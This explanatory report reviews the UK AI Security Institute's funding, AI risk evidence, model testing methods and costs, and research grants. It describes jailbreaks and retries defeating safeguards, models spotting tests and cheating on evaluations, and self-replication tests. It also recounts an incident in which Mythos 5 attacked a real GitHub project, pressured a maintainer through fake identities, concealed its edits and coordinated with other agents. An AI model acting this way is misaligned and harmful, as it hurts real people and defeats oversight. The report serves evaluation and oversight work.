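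The Spending Review due in 2027 will set the budgets that follow these plans. Negotiations usually start from what a body already receives, so the timing of the £120m could affect the institute's funding after the money is spent. If the new money lasts until 2029-30 and the Treasury treats it as part of the institute's normal budget, the institute will negotiate from a base of around £100m a year. If the Treasury treats it as a temporary addition, the base will be £60m, and the institute will have to win the extra £40m again to keep the staff it has hired.

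## Do risks rise as AI becomes more capable and more widely used?

The government's case for the £120m depends on two trends. In a Cabinet Office press release of 12 October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, ministers justified a set of security measures by saying that AI was becoming "more capable and used more widely". Greater capability increases the damage that one failure or one criminal can do, and wider use creates more opportunities for damage even if the systems never improve.

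Suppose companies give AI agents a million tasks a year, one task in 100,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs £50,000. The yearly cost is £500,000. If the number of tasks triples, the cost rises to £1.5m, but safeguards that cut the failure rate by two-thirds would bring it back to £500,000. If each failure then costs four times as much because the agents control more important systems, the yearly cost rises to £2m.

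The government is therefore predicting that more capable and more widely used AI will add more risk than it removes, and it could be wrong. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, and defenders can use it too. In commercial aviation, passenger numbers grew for decades while deaths fell, because each flight became so much safer. But if most of the danger from AI lies in one event every 20 years, several years without one are little evidence of whether the risk has gone up.

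### Cyber attacks

The evidence on capability is strongest for hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The institute grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone with one to three years in the job. Two years later, the best models completed 50%, and one had completed an expert-level task, which normally requires more than ten years' experience.

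The institute also estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that a model can do alone. In the 2025 report, that time was doubling about every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 the institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had beaten that trend. METR, a non-profit research group, has found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

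These growth rates are less precise than they look. Only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models complete nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the full extent of their abilities. The institute also limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do.

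The institute's harder tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into or take over in a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model had completed it before April 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on a much tougher network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of the OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

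According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The article cautions that the simulated company had no security team watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the attack with the released version.

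The National Cyber Security Centre still took the result seriously. In the same week, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) and told organisations to reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

Tests on real products give a more moderate picture. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular set models to attack real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. This is still a very large improvement between two models from the same company, which makes it difficult to dismiss the institute's results as a quirk of its simulated networks.

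### Agents acting alone

An agent can also do damage that nobody intended, and the longer it can work without help, the more damage it can do before anyone notices. According to AISI, the best models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. If METR's doubling time has held since then, the length of the tasks that models can complete at that success rate has grown about sixteenfold, from an hour to roughly two working days.

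The institute has also tested whether models could copy themselves to other computers, an ability that would make a misbehaving system hard to switch off. On 11 simplified exercises, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They were good at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a copy on a new machine and keep it running. A 60% score does not mean a 60% chance of escape, because a real attempt would require completing all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

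### Biology

In biology, models know much more than they have helped people do. AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended questions about biology, and by 2025 they scored up to 60% higher than people with PhDs. Non-experts who used a frontier model also had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure, compared with people who had only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that help carries over to physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the best AI models of the time, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the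 AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

The trial showed no significant benefit from AI, but it could easily have missed one. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few people finished that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

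*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. One explanation for the difference between computer and laboratory results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn through hands-on practice. If that were the only reason, better chatbots would not help novices much in the laboratory.

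Rodriguez, Mak and Admans cast doubt on it in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they reread the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, focusing on a task that required participants to choose and join DNA fragments. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used fragments and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The other 31 could not have succeeded however skilled they were in the lab, and the models had often given wrong advice.

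Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find a larger benefit, though better answers to old questions don't prove that it would. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case for newer models. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

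The institute has been more positive about AI's usefulness for laboratory work. It reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more did better. It gave no figures with that claim. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check.

Some developers of specialised biology models withhold technical details to prevent misuse. In its newest biology test, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI examined whether general-purpose coding agents could recreate such tools from limited information. If they can, withholding details protects less than developers hope, and a lack of manual skill would not stop someone from recreating the tools.

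### Persuasion

AI is now better than skilled humans at changing people's minds in a text conversation. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either a debater or an AI model, and rated it again. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money.

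Much of the models' advantage seems to come from the volume of text they produce. They replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. A model held to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later.

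In these experiments, a persuasive conversation always takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when persuasion has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot for 3,160 American voters to use as an everyday assistant. For one group, it quietly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it an opening. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a finer scale based on three questions showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

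The covert version failed partly because the chatbot rarely mentioned basic income. The subject came up in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. People whose conversations offered more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much weaker than a full argument. Some users also noticed, and the group rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

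Together, the studies suggest that a model's capability is a poor guide to harm when the harm depends on people's habits. AISI found that persuasiveness grew with model size, so later models will probably be at least as persuasive as those in the first study. But a stronger model would not by itself make people discuss politics more often. Velez and colleagues, however, tested only one issue and used a deliberately restrained instruction. A company that trained its model to persuade, or whose users had trusted it for years, might be more persuasive.

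### Safeguards and defences

Safeguards have improved, but not everywhere. AISI's experts took ten minutes to find a general method for getting forbidden answers about biology from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Yet they found such a method for every system they tested, and protection outside biology was often much weaker. More capable models were not reliably harder to trick, because resistance depended mainly on how much work the developer had put into safeguards.

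More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber tests, which use tricks to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. An attacker could offset this by trying about five times as often, which is easy to automate, unless the company spots the attempts and closes the account.

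A developer can do neither once anyone can download the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the safeguards on recent downloadable models as little obstacle to the institute's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeat attempts got past the refusal. A long run on a cyber range cost an estimated $1.19 with that model, against about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The leading downloadable models trailed the most capable models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, so a closed model's safeguards may delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only about half a year. That delay is still useful if defenders spend it fixing their systems.

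Defenders have some of the same AI tools as attackers. Two government pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in public systems, according to the Cabinet Office. This is good evidence that more capable AI helps defenders too, but a count of repairs does not show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Large organisations with good security staff may end up better protected, while a small council that takes months to install updates may become more vulnerable.

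### Wider use

AI use is growing, but good British figures are scarce. In an AISI survey of 2,028 people, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. In another survey, 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Both surveys measured use at a single point in time, so they don't show how fast it is growing.

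The number of users is also a weak measure of risk. A million more people asking for recipes would add almost no risk, while a few hundred agents with permission to move money could add a lot. The institute came closer to measuring risk when it examined more than 1,000 publicly listed tools that connect AI to financial services. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new tools let agents carry out transactions as well as read data. However, the institute counted what developers offered, and some tools may have had hardly any users.

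As AI is more widely used, risk can grow faster than the number of agents, because agents increasingly deal with one another. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950. One agent may pass on a wrong figure, a second may rely on it, and a third may take their agreement as confirmation. Agents built on the same model may also share a weakness, so a trick that works on one works on all of them at once. A test of a single agent would miss these failures. They also make it harder to separate the two halves of the government's claim, capability and wider use, because wider use can make each failure larger as well as more likely. The Cabinet Office expects that a major incident involving agents could spread more quickly and widely than the emergencies governments normally plan for, which is a reasonable forecast but not yet a measured result.

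### Counting incidents

Existing incident reports can't show whether wider use of AI is causing more harm. The best documented case is the institute's own. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission in 10 of 122 runs of a July 2026 cyber test.

Ten in 122 is about 8%, but that rate isn't a guide to ordinary use, because the institute had given the agents a hacking task and internet access and had disabled some safety filters. The summer's reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute may also partly reflect closer attention, because one disclosure prompts other organisations to search their records. Companies that search carefully and publish what they find will look worse than those that do neither.

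Near misses are even harder to count, because when staff stop an AI agent in time, there is no victim to complain. In October the government promised to look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, but it has not yet worked out the details.

The government's claim that risks rise as AI becomes more capable is therefore much better supported than its claim that they rise with wider use, and the evidence is strongest for cyber attacks. Models clearly contain more knowledge of biology than they used to, but their effect on what a beginner can do in a laboratory is still uncertain. Wider use almost certainly creates more opportunities for harm. Whether total harm is rising depends on how fast each use is becoming safer, and no public figures show that.

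Measuring whether risks are rising would take two sets of numbers covering the same organisations and years. One is the amount of work agents do, such as the number of tasks per sector, with a separate count for agents that can spend money or change important systems. The other is the number of incidents and near misses, graded by severity under a common definition. Random checks of agents' activity records would help show how many incidents the voluntary reports miss. For cyber crime, investigators would also need to record whether AI made an attack possible or only made it cheaper.

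Both the total number of incidents and the rate per task are necessary because either could mislead on its own. If agents' tasks grew from 10 million to 50 million in a year while serious incidents rose from 20 to 40, a minister could correctly say that incidents had doubled, and an AI company could correctly say that the rate per task had fallen by 60%.

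## Testing new AI models: how it is done and what it costs

The Treasury put testing first among the three uses of the £120m. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, and that work is a good example of what a test involves.

### One test from start to finish

The institute first agrees terms of access with the developer, which grants access voluntarily. They must settle which version of the model the testers will get, for how long, and whether the testers may switch off the filters that protect the released product. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the testers turned off the model's cyber classifiers, which are programs that block hacking attempts. With the classifiers on, the testers would have learned less about what the model itself attempts.

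Testers next choose a specific risk, because "Is this model safe?" is too broad to test. After the summer's incidents, the institute asked whether GPT-6 Astra would attack anyone outside a cyber security exercise when told only to complete the exercise. The testers looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in a shared program so that everyone who installs it lets the attacker in.

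The testers then build tasks that put the model in that position. A single scenario could mislead them, because a model may react to an accidental detail. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) used 100 scenarios to compare eight models on the same risk.

The institute used Petri to run GPT-6 Astra safely. Petri is a tool that uses other AI models to simulate the computers and people the tested model deals with. When GPT-6 Astra issued a command, Petri generated a plausible reply, and nothing reached the internet.

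A test result is hard to interpret without a comparison. In one comparison, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. When AISI tests ability, it also compares models with people, such as PhD-level scientists and cyber security experts.

Testers check the safeguards separately, because a test with the filters off does not show what a customer could get out of the released model. They turn the filters back on and try to get past them. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute published an automated method for doing this against the best-defended systems, and in July it described its attempts to fool the monitoring that AI companies use internally.

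Finally, the institute reports to the government and to the developer, which may still have time to fix a fault. It must also decide what to publish. A full account of a successful attack lets other scientists check the work, but it can help criminals. The institute keeps some of its cyber tasks private, which also prevents developers from training models on the answers. It published a short article and a technical report about GPT-6 Astra on 28 September.

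### Why a cheap test can mislead

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a model's score depends on how much computing the testers let it use. MLex reported on the new briefing on 3 July 2026 in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*.

Testers usually measure a model's computing use in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. An agent uses tokens to plan, act, check its work and recover from mistakes. If it reaches the token limit before finishing, the attempt counts as a failure, and the testers cannot tell whether the model lacked the skill or needed more tokens.

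As the institute raised the token limit step by step, success on its shorter cyber tasks rose steadily. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. The newest models were still improving at more than 100 million.

Allowing more tokens per task greatly increased the headline measure, which is the institute's estimate of the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. The best models managed hacking tasks of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. An official who saw only the lower figure would badly underestimate what the models could do.

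Low token limits also make tests understate how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. The institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks came from tests with the limit of 2.5 million tokens. For models released in the past year, growth was about 60% faster with 50 million tokens. If the 4.7-month figure also holds for those models at the lower limit, their doubling time at the higher limit is about three months.

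A limit on tokens affects results most on long tasks. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, the institute found that models needed more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. As a rough guide, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour's work takes millions and a week's work takes billions.

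That guide is very rough. The briefing also describes the tokens needed as growing roughly in proportion to human time, or somewhat more slowly. A 40-hour week contains 2,400 minutes, so if one minute's work needs 5,000 tokens, a week's work would need about 12 million, far short of billions. Measured runs are a better basis for a budget.

More computing helped most on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on public software tests by about 25%, but on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual token limit. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks.

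A low limit can still help testers estimate what an attacker with little money could do today. But the price of tokens keeps falling, so an attack that only a rich organisation can afford this year may soon be cheap. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a technical paper, recommends reporting results across a range of budgets and comparing models at equal ones. The institute now tests models at several budgets and is trying to work out the smallest that gives a reliable answer. It is also developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

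### What a test costs

Longer tasks, repeated runs and more models each multiply the cost of testing. The table assumes that the institute has 20 cyber tasks and pays £1 per million tokens. Real prices vary widely. A long run on one of the institute's simulated networks cost about 70 times as much with Claude Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The token limits in the first two rows come from the July briefing, and the third is a round number for a week of human work.

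| Test of 20 tasks | Tokens per run | Runs per task | Models | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 2.5 million | 5 | 1 | £250 |
| Larger budget | 50 million | 5 | 1 | £5,000 |
| Week-long tasks | 1 billion | 5 | 1 | £100,000 |
| More runs | 1 billion | 20 | 1 | £400,000 |
| More models | 1 billion | 20 | 8 | £3.2m |

The last test costs 12,800 times as much as the first and would take about a twentieth of the institute's planned £60m for a year. Running it again with safeguards switched on would double the cost. The institute might pay less if developers gave it free access to their models, but it would then depend on them to cover part of the cost of testing as well as to permit it.

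Repeated runs are expensive but hard to avoid, because the most worrying behaviour may be rare. If a model attacks outsiders in one run out of 100, a tester who does ten runs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing. The tester would need about 300 runs to bring that chance down to 5%. The institute has released a free tool, optstop, that can save some of the extra runs by ending testing where an estimate is precise and continuing where it is uncertain.

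Staff probably cost more than computing. Assuming again, this time that the institute has 150 technical specialists and that each costs £150,000 a year, including pensions and office space, they cost £22.5m a year in total. The £3.2m test costs as much as employing about 21 specialists for a year. The institute would also need some of its specialists to design the tasks and interpret the results.

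Comparison groups of human experts are another large cost. Having three experts attempt each of the 20 week-long tasks would take 2,400 hours, or £240,000 at an assumed £100 an hour. That is more than twice the cost of five runs with one model. However, the institute can reuse the human results for every later model until the tasks become too easy.

The remaining large cost is a secure place to run the tests, with isolated machines, controls on network traffic and people or programs monitoring for trouble. This spending is tempting to cut because it doesn't raise a model's score.

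### Models that recognise a test

A larger budget does not help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. In their study of the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of the analysis because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack at all in that part, but the researchers thought this apparent improvement might partly reflect the model's greater awareness that it was in an alignment test.

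Bad behaviour in a simulation is also hard to interpret. A model that attacks after correctly stating that nobody is real might not have attacked outside the test. The researchers still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because some models also describe real surroundings as simulated.

The institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage AI safety research and whether they could tell a test from real use. In another experiment in spring 2026, the institute put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

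Models can also cheat, which inflates their scores. In July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. To catch cheating, testers have to study the record of what the model did as well as its final answer. This is slow when a run is many millions of tokens long, even with software to help.

### Too little time

Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. The 11 days in between mattered because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint British and American test in which the model performed well below the best recent models at cyber tasks. The two institutes' preliminary assessment was a sensible compromise between speed and thoroughness.

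Some problems may not appear in a short test. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it used agents based on Claude Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, which argues for gradual release and continued monitoring. Extra money can pay for 100 parallel runs and for staff to prepare tasks before a model arrives, but it cannot make up for a week of access that the developer does not give.

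### The July 2026 incident

Testing can also cause harm if the tester fails to contain the model, as several organisations discovered in the summer of 2026. OpenAI described a test by the security company Irregular in which the target's invented name happened to match a real web address. A set-up mistake had left the test connected to the internet, and the model broke into the real website. Anthropic found four incidents in tests built by a partner that had told the model it had no internet access when it did.

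The UK institute's incident was different because its staff had deliberately switched on internet access to give the agents the tools a human attacker would have. The test compared two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to find a protected piece of data. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was used in 43 of the runs, with its usual cyber safeguards off.

Between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of those runs, or about one in five. AISI recorded 17 separate actions. The other two actions it recorded came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

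In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to get the data by the permitted routes and turned to a real software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It submitted a malicious change to the project, researched the maintainers, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code.

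One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them, so the nine runs were not fully independent. This makes one in five a poor estimate of how often the model would do this on its own.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. The institute found that no harm had resulted, but admitted that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

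On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. They later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted. The institute published its report on 4 August.

In some runs, faulty test instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by exceeding its task. The institute also had not told the agent to avoid attacking or deceiving outsiders, because it did not think a model with alignment training needed telling. But Mythos 5 also broke the limits in some runs where it had everything it needed, so bad instructions are only part of the explanation.

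### What the October investigations found

The institute and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the institute wanted to know how far the model's alignment, in addition to the weak containment, had contributed to the incident. During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The investigators wanted to know whether the attack depended on that mistake.

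On long tasks, an agent's software periodically condenses the agent's earlier work into a summary, and the agent continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. In separate trials, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

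After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every trial, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25 trials.

The researchers also listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for their conclusions about the maintainer. Mythos 5 used such reasons more than any other model they tested. For instance, it noticed that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing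 Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports the institute's caution that the reasoning may have caused the attack or only justified a plan already under way.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models, all from Anthropic.

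Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also counts nine runs in which Mythos 5 exceeded its task. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe. When Anthropic restarted the model from the middle or later stages of the attack, it stopped on its own only 2% of the time, according to Tech Times UK. In a separate test with added evidence that the targets were real, it stopped 5% of the time.

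In both investigations, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a point where it had already chosen its plan or begun to carry it out. These percentages are therefore better evidence that it rarely abandons an attack than that it often starts one. They do not mean that it attacks in 95% or more of cyber tests.

The findings also mean that the institute's spending on monitoring should cover what agents do as well as what they write. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident that Anthropic had analysed earlier. The company's system for checking records afterwards would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in that case, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. In the institute's incident, the alert came from network traffic, which does not depend on how a model explains its actions.

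### What changed afterwards

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in cyber tests. METR is to review the incident independently.

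Several teams did this work, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. If it took 20 people two months, it cost about £500,000 at the staff rate assumed earlier, not counting the tests the institute could not run in the meantime.

The test of GPT-6 Astra took place in this period, in a simulated environment that made a repeat of July impossible. But a simulation is easier for a model to recognise. Real internet access makes a test more convincing but also more dangerous, so the institute has to compromise. More money could pay for detailed copies of websites and networks, which would let the institute give up less realism for safety.

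### Signs that testing has improved

Between January and late October 2026, the institute published four reports that each focused on testing one named new model: Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. All four were about cyber security. This is a rough baseline for later comparison. Regular reports on other risks, covering models from more developers, would suggest that the money had widened the testing. Because the institute does not publish all its work, a better measure would be an annual count of all models tested, with the number of days it had access to each before release.

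The quality of the reports is just as important. A good report would include the token budget, the number of runs and whether the model was still improving when the test ended. The institute had only six day-long cyber tasks in May 2026, so a larger set, with times from human experts, would be a clear advance. Bigger token budgets would be weaker evidence of progress, because falling prices could make them affordable without any of the £120m.

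For containment, the baseline is the July incident, when the agents' unsanctioned activity began three days before the alert and the institute stopped the runs within an hour of it. Effective monitoring should cut those three days to minutes. A rise in reported near misses could be a good sign at first, if the institute was catching actions it used to overlook.

The strongest sign would be a developer fixing a fault or delaying a release because of the institute's results. To show this, the institute would have to report what it found, what the developer changed, and whether a second test confirmed that the change worked.

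## Research and technical standards: what the institute funds and writes

The Treasury's other two purposes for the £120m are research and technical standards. A test can show that a model attacks strangers, but researchers still have to find out how to stop it, and other developers then have to adopt the fix. The institute does some of this research itself and pays outsiders to do the rest.

The institute's staff can work with unreleased models and national security officials, which few academics can do. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute pays less than the private sector but has still attracted top technical people. Grants reach people who would never join the civil service, such as a physicist with an idea for training models. They also end on a fixed date, which suits temporary funding.

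### Work by the institute's own staff

The AI Security Institute's blog lists a broad range of projects, including 2026 studies of whether chatbots say they are AI when a user asks, how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter the user, and whether agents can break out of isolated test environments.

A project from October 2026 examined protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the data before training such a model. The institute found that filtering removed the dangerous knowledge without much damage to the model's other knowledge, but the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it, so a developer who relied on filtering alone could be badly mistaken about how safe the model was.

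The institute also gives away the software it uses for testing. Its main tool, Inspect, has been free since spring 2024. A tester writes a task, chooses what the model may use and sets a rule for scoring the result. Inspect runs the task on any number of models and logs every step so another team can repeat the test. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and more than 240 people have contributed to its code, according to the AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. The Playbook, from June 2026, is a guide to everything else a testing team needs, such as secure places to run untrusted code and a way to control what it spends on models.

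Apollo Research, which tests AI models, dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because some of Inspect's features would have taken it months to build. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments' institutes use it too. This is good evidence that the institute's research is useful to others. The source is the institute's own announcement, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite for the tools' adoption, but the named users could object if it were wrong. Both named users are testers, so their choice shows that Inspect makes testing easier, but it is little evidence that developers have made their models any safer.

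### The Challenge Fund

Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four subjects for the £5m Challenge Fund: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Societal resilience means society's ability to cope when AI fails or criminals misuse it, for example in hospitals, banks or power grids.

Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply for between £50,000 and £200,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. The £5m would therefore fund 25 projects at the largest grant size or 100 at the smallest. At the staff cost assumed earlier, £200,000 would pay for one of the institute's own specialists for 16 months.

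Applicants first sent a short proposal. If it passed, they worked with a member of the institute's staff on a full application. The process was supposed to take eight to ten weeks, which is fast for public research funding. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on agreed milestones. This protects taxpayers if a project stalls, but a small charity may struggle to pay its staff while it waits for the money.

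Turner reported in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* that the fund gave priority to work that would not happen without it. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because every applicant has a reason to say that their project depends on the grant.

An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on how AI could disrupt wider systems such as financial markets. Each grant was capped at £200,000, so the scheme cost at most £4m.

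### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is much larger. The institute launched it in July 2025 with more than £15m, and new partners brought the total to £27m in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff assessed them all and shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board then picked the first 60 projects. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

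Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m. If the 60 projects shared the whole £27m, the average grant was £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. Recipients could also be offered computing power, advice from the institute's alignment team and introductions to private investors.

Only part of the £27m is British public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6m, about a fifth, and the other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, charitable funders and the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes. Some partners appear to pay for researchers in their own countries. Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reported that the Canadian safety institute's research programme funded two of its projects. Subtracting £27m from the UK institute's budget would therefore understate what it has left for other work.

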